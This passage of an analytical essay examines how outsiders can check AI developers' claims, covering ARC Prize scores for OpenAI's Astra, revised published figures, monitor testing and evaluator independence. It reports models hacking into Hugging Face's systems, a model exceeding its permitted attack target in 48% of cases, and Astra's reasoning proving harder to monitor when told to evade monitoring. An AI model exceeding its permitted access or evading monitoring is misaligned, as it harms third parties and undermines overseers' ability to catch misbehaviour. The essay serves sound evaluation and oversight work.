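Allowing every kind of harness would make the test nearly meaningless. Noqta describes a harness built around particular public games, with which an older Claude model scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. According to Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would forbid harnesses made for the test but allow general settings that every customer can use. OpenAI's two settings are the kind he would allow.

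OpenAI's advantage in this dispute was that it knew how to get the best results from its models. It named the two settings and explained what each did, so ARC Prize could turn them on and check the scores itself instead of taking OpenAI's word. ARC Prize could therefore accept OpenAI's reason for distrusting the official score, and the foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

OpenAI and ARC Prize still disagree about what the score means. The Next Web describes OpenAI as declaring the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra meets this definition. The games Astra was scored on have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

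ARC Prize makes tests, so it has some interest in there being something left to test. But when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before anyone had come near a perfect score, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not invent this objection to save its position. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people do. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

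### Good and bad news in one announcement

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI also assesses the model's safety, calling it the company's most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows its users' intentions and limits. OpenAI built a new test based on an earlier incident in which its models hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

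A failure rate of zero is stronger evidence when it comes from more attempts. If a model has no failures in *n* independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 3% after 100 attempts and 0.3% after 1,000. OpenAI also built the test after the incident and trained Astra. If the training included situations much like those in the test, the model might do worse in less familiar ones.

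In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch misbehavior, so this result counted against Astra in an announcement meant to promote it. Like the rejection from the dealer's own appraiser, it deserves more trust than praise from the same source.

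OpenAI adds that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. This explanation makes the bad result less worrying, so it doesn't get the extra credibility that the bad result gets. Readers of industry-funded drug trials have to separate data from conclusions in the same way.

An action that hurts a developer's own interests is usually better evidence of what the developer believes than an announcement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A break-in at another company is hard to keep secret, so OpenAI may have had little choice about admitting it. The pause is stronger evidence because it delayed work the company wanted to do. It shows that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but not that its safeguards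 were adequate when training resumed.

### Fixing the test before the result

Several of these disputes would have been narrower if the developer had written down in advance which result would count as dangerous. It couldn't then have quietly changed that standard after seeing the result. Critics who had accepted the standard beforehand would also have had to accept the verdict, whatever they thought of the developer.

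Anthropic set its thresholds in advance, but some of the staff it surveyed had a different threshold in mind. The word "dramatic" leaves similar room for argument. A threshold helps only if two people who disagree about the model would still agree on whether it had crossed it. A threshold can also go out of date, as Anthropic's autonomy tests did when Opus 4.6 became too good for them.

Developers can also change their figures after publication. The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five measurements had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of cases in which it made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Most of the changes favoured Astra, but two of Anthropic's scores went up. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, harness and run.

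Readers could judge that defence if they knew how many questions the test had. With 200 questions, 4.2% and 2% mean about eight errors and four, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 5,000 questions, they mean 210 errors and 100, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the number of questions in Astra's system card and could not find it. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who thinks late changes are routine, suggests that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

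A plan fixed in advance can still be a bad one. ARC Prize chose its standard harness before it tested Sol, and OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about that harness. ARC Prize handled the complaint well by keeping the original test, adding the new one and labelling both. If it had replaced the old score with the new one, nobody could have compared Astra with earlier models under the same conditions.

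### Grading without knowing the answer someone wants

Outsiders can also reduce the influence of a stake by hiding information from raters. For Anthropic's index, people could rate a sample of the records stripped of dates and any mention of how the work would count. If they put about 26% of the August work at level 4 and almost none of the February work, critics would have a reason to accept the figure without trusting Anthropic or Claude.

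This would be hard to do thoroughly, because a message about a particular model reveals when it was written, and only people with access to confidential records could do the rating. The staff survey would be simpler to fix. Anthropic could word the question neutrally, as METR recommends, and then follow up with all sixteen people or a few chosen at random.

Evaluators can test a developer's safeguards by secretly planting harmful actions for them to catch. Mint reports that a monitor at Anthropic checks every action of its AI agents before they carry it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Such a low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful, or that the monitor missed most of what they tried. If evaluators planted a thousand harmful actions and the monitor caught 990,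 it would seem much more likely that the agents rarely tried anything harmful. The monitor might still miss kinds of harm that the evaluators hadn't thought of.

### Letting outsiders repeat the work

Sharing the evidence works best when checking it takes no judgement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't affect whether the steps are valid. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. A valid proof also doesn't show how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to Alpoge, so outsiders would need a record of who did what to settle that.

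Most claims about AI models have to be tested rather than proved, and the tests need protection from the developers whose models they measure. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize keeps some puzzles private so that developers can't train their models on them, and publishes replays of what a model did in each game. Staff and board members must disclose any interest in an AI company, including past or future jobs there, and withdraw from decisions about its models. A panel of three academics reviews the methods, but not each result.

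ARC Prize still depends on the developers. It accepts donations and free computing from them, which it discloses, and says donors have no influence over results. To run a test, it has to send its private puzzles through the developer's systems and rely on the developer's agreement not to keep them. With OpenAI's settings switched on, it can't read the reasoning that Astra carries from one move to the next, so it can confirm that the score is real but only partly see how the model achieved it.

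Cost also limits outside testing. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000 and bases a score on a single run. The costs it lists for Astra range from $17,332 to $49,791, so it seems either to have made an exception or to count runs differently. Few outsiders could afford to repeat such a test often enough to learn how much the score varies by chance.

Outsiders can also run out of tests hard enough to measure a model. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a public test can no longer distinguish a very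 capable model from a dangerous one, a developer's private evidence carries more weight.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can examine a developer's private evidence if the developer gives them access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down to let safety measures catch up. Ghaffary reports that, as part of this effort, Anthropic planned to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to its employees'. Other executives responded differently. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

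METR's separate, months-long project at Anthropic shows what such evaluators can and can't do for the public. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

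Readers have to take METR's word for much of its assessment. For example, METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis behind the conclusion, so outsiders who disagree cannot examine METR's reasoning.

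McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too. The second reason is serious, because a company worried about the pace of AI has grounds for not publishing instructions. The first plainly serves the company's own interest, and Anthropic decided what to remove. The public would have to take less on trust if someone else made that decision, or if a second team saw the unredacted evidence and reached its own conclusion before reading METR's.

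Anthropic had more power over METR's earlier review of the staff survey, because it could have blocked publication entirely. It didn't, although the review was critical. Anthropic had also allowed METR to tell people that the review was under way, which makes a veto less damaging because people will notice if the review never appears. If developers can commission reviews in secret and veto them, the public may see only the favourable ones. Even an unused veto could lead a reviewer to soften its criticism. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them.

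Embedded evaluators may also come to think like the company they evaluate. They use its data, talk to its staff and depend on it for future access, so they may make similar mistakes. Using evaluators from several organizations should help, especially if some bring their own tests and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

All these arrangements need the developer's consent. ETV Bharat notes that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. A developer couldn't refuse a legally required audit or delay it until the results looked better. To be independent, the auditor would also need income and access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

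What a law requires the auditor to check would matter just as much. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had carried out its survey could have reported that the company asked sixteen people, contacted the five who gave alarming answers and recorded what they said. METR's most serious criticism was that the survey question couldn't have established a very low risk, whatever the sixteen had answered. To notice that, an auditor needs enough expertise to judge the developer's reasoning, and many people with that expertise probably either have worked for a developer or hope to.
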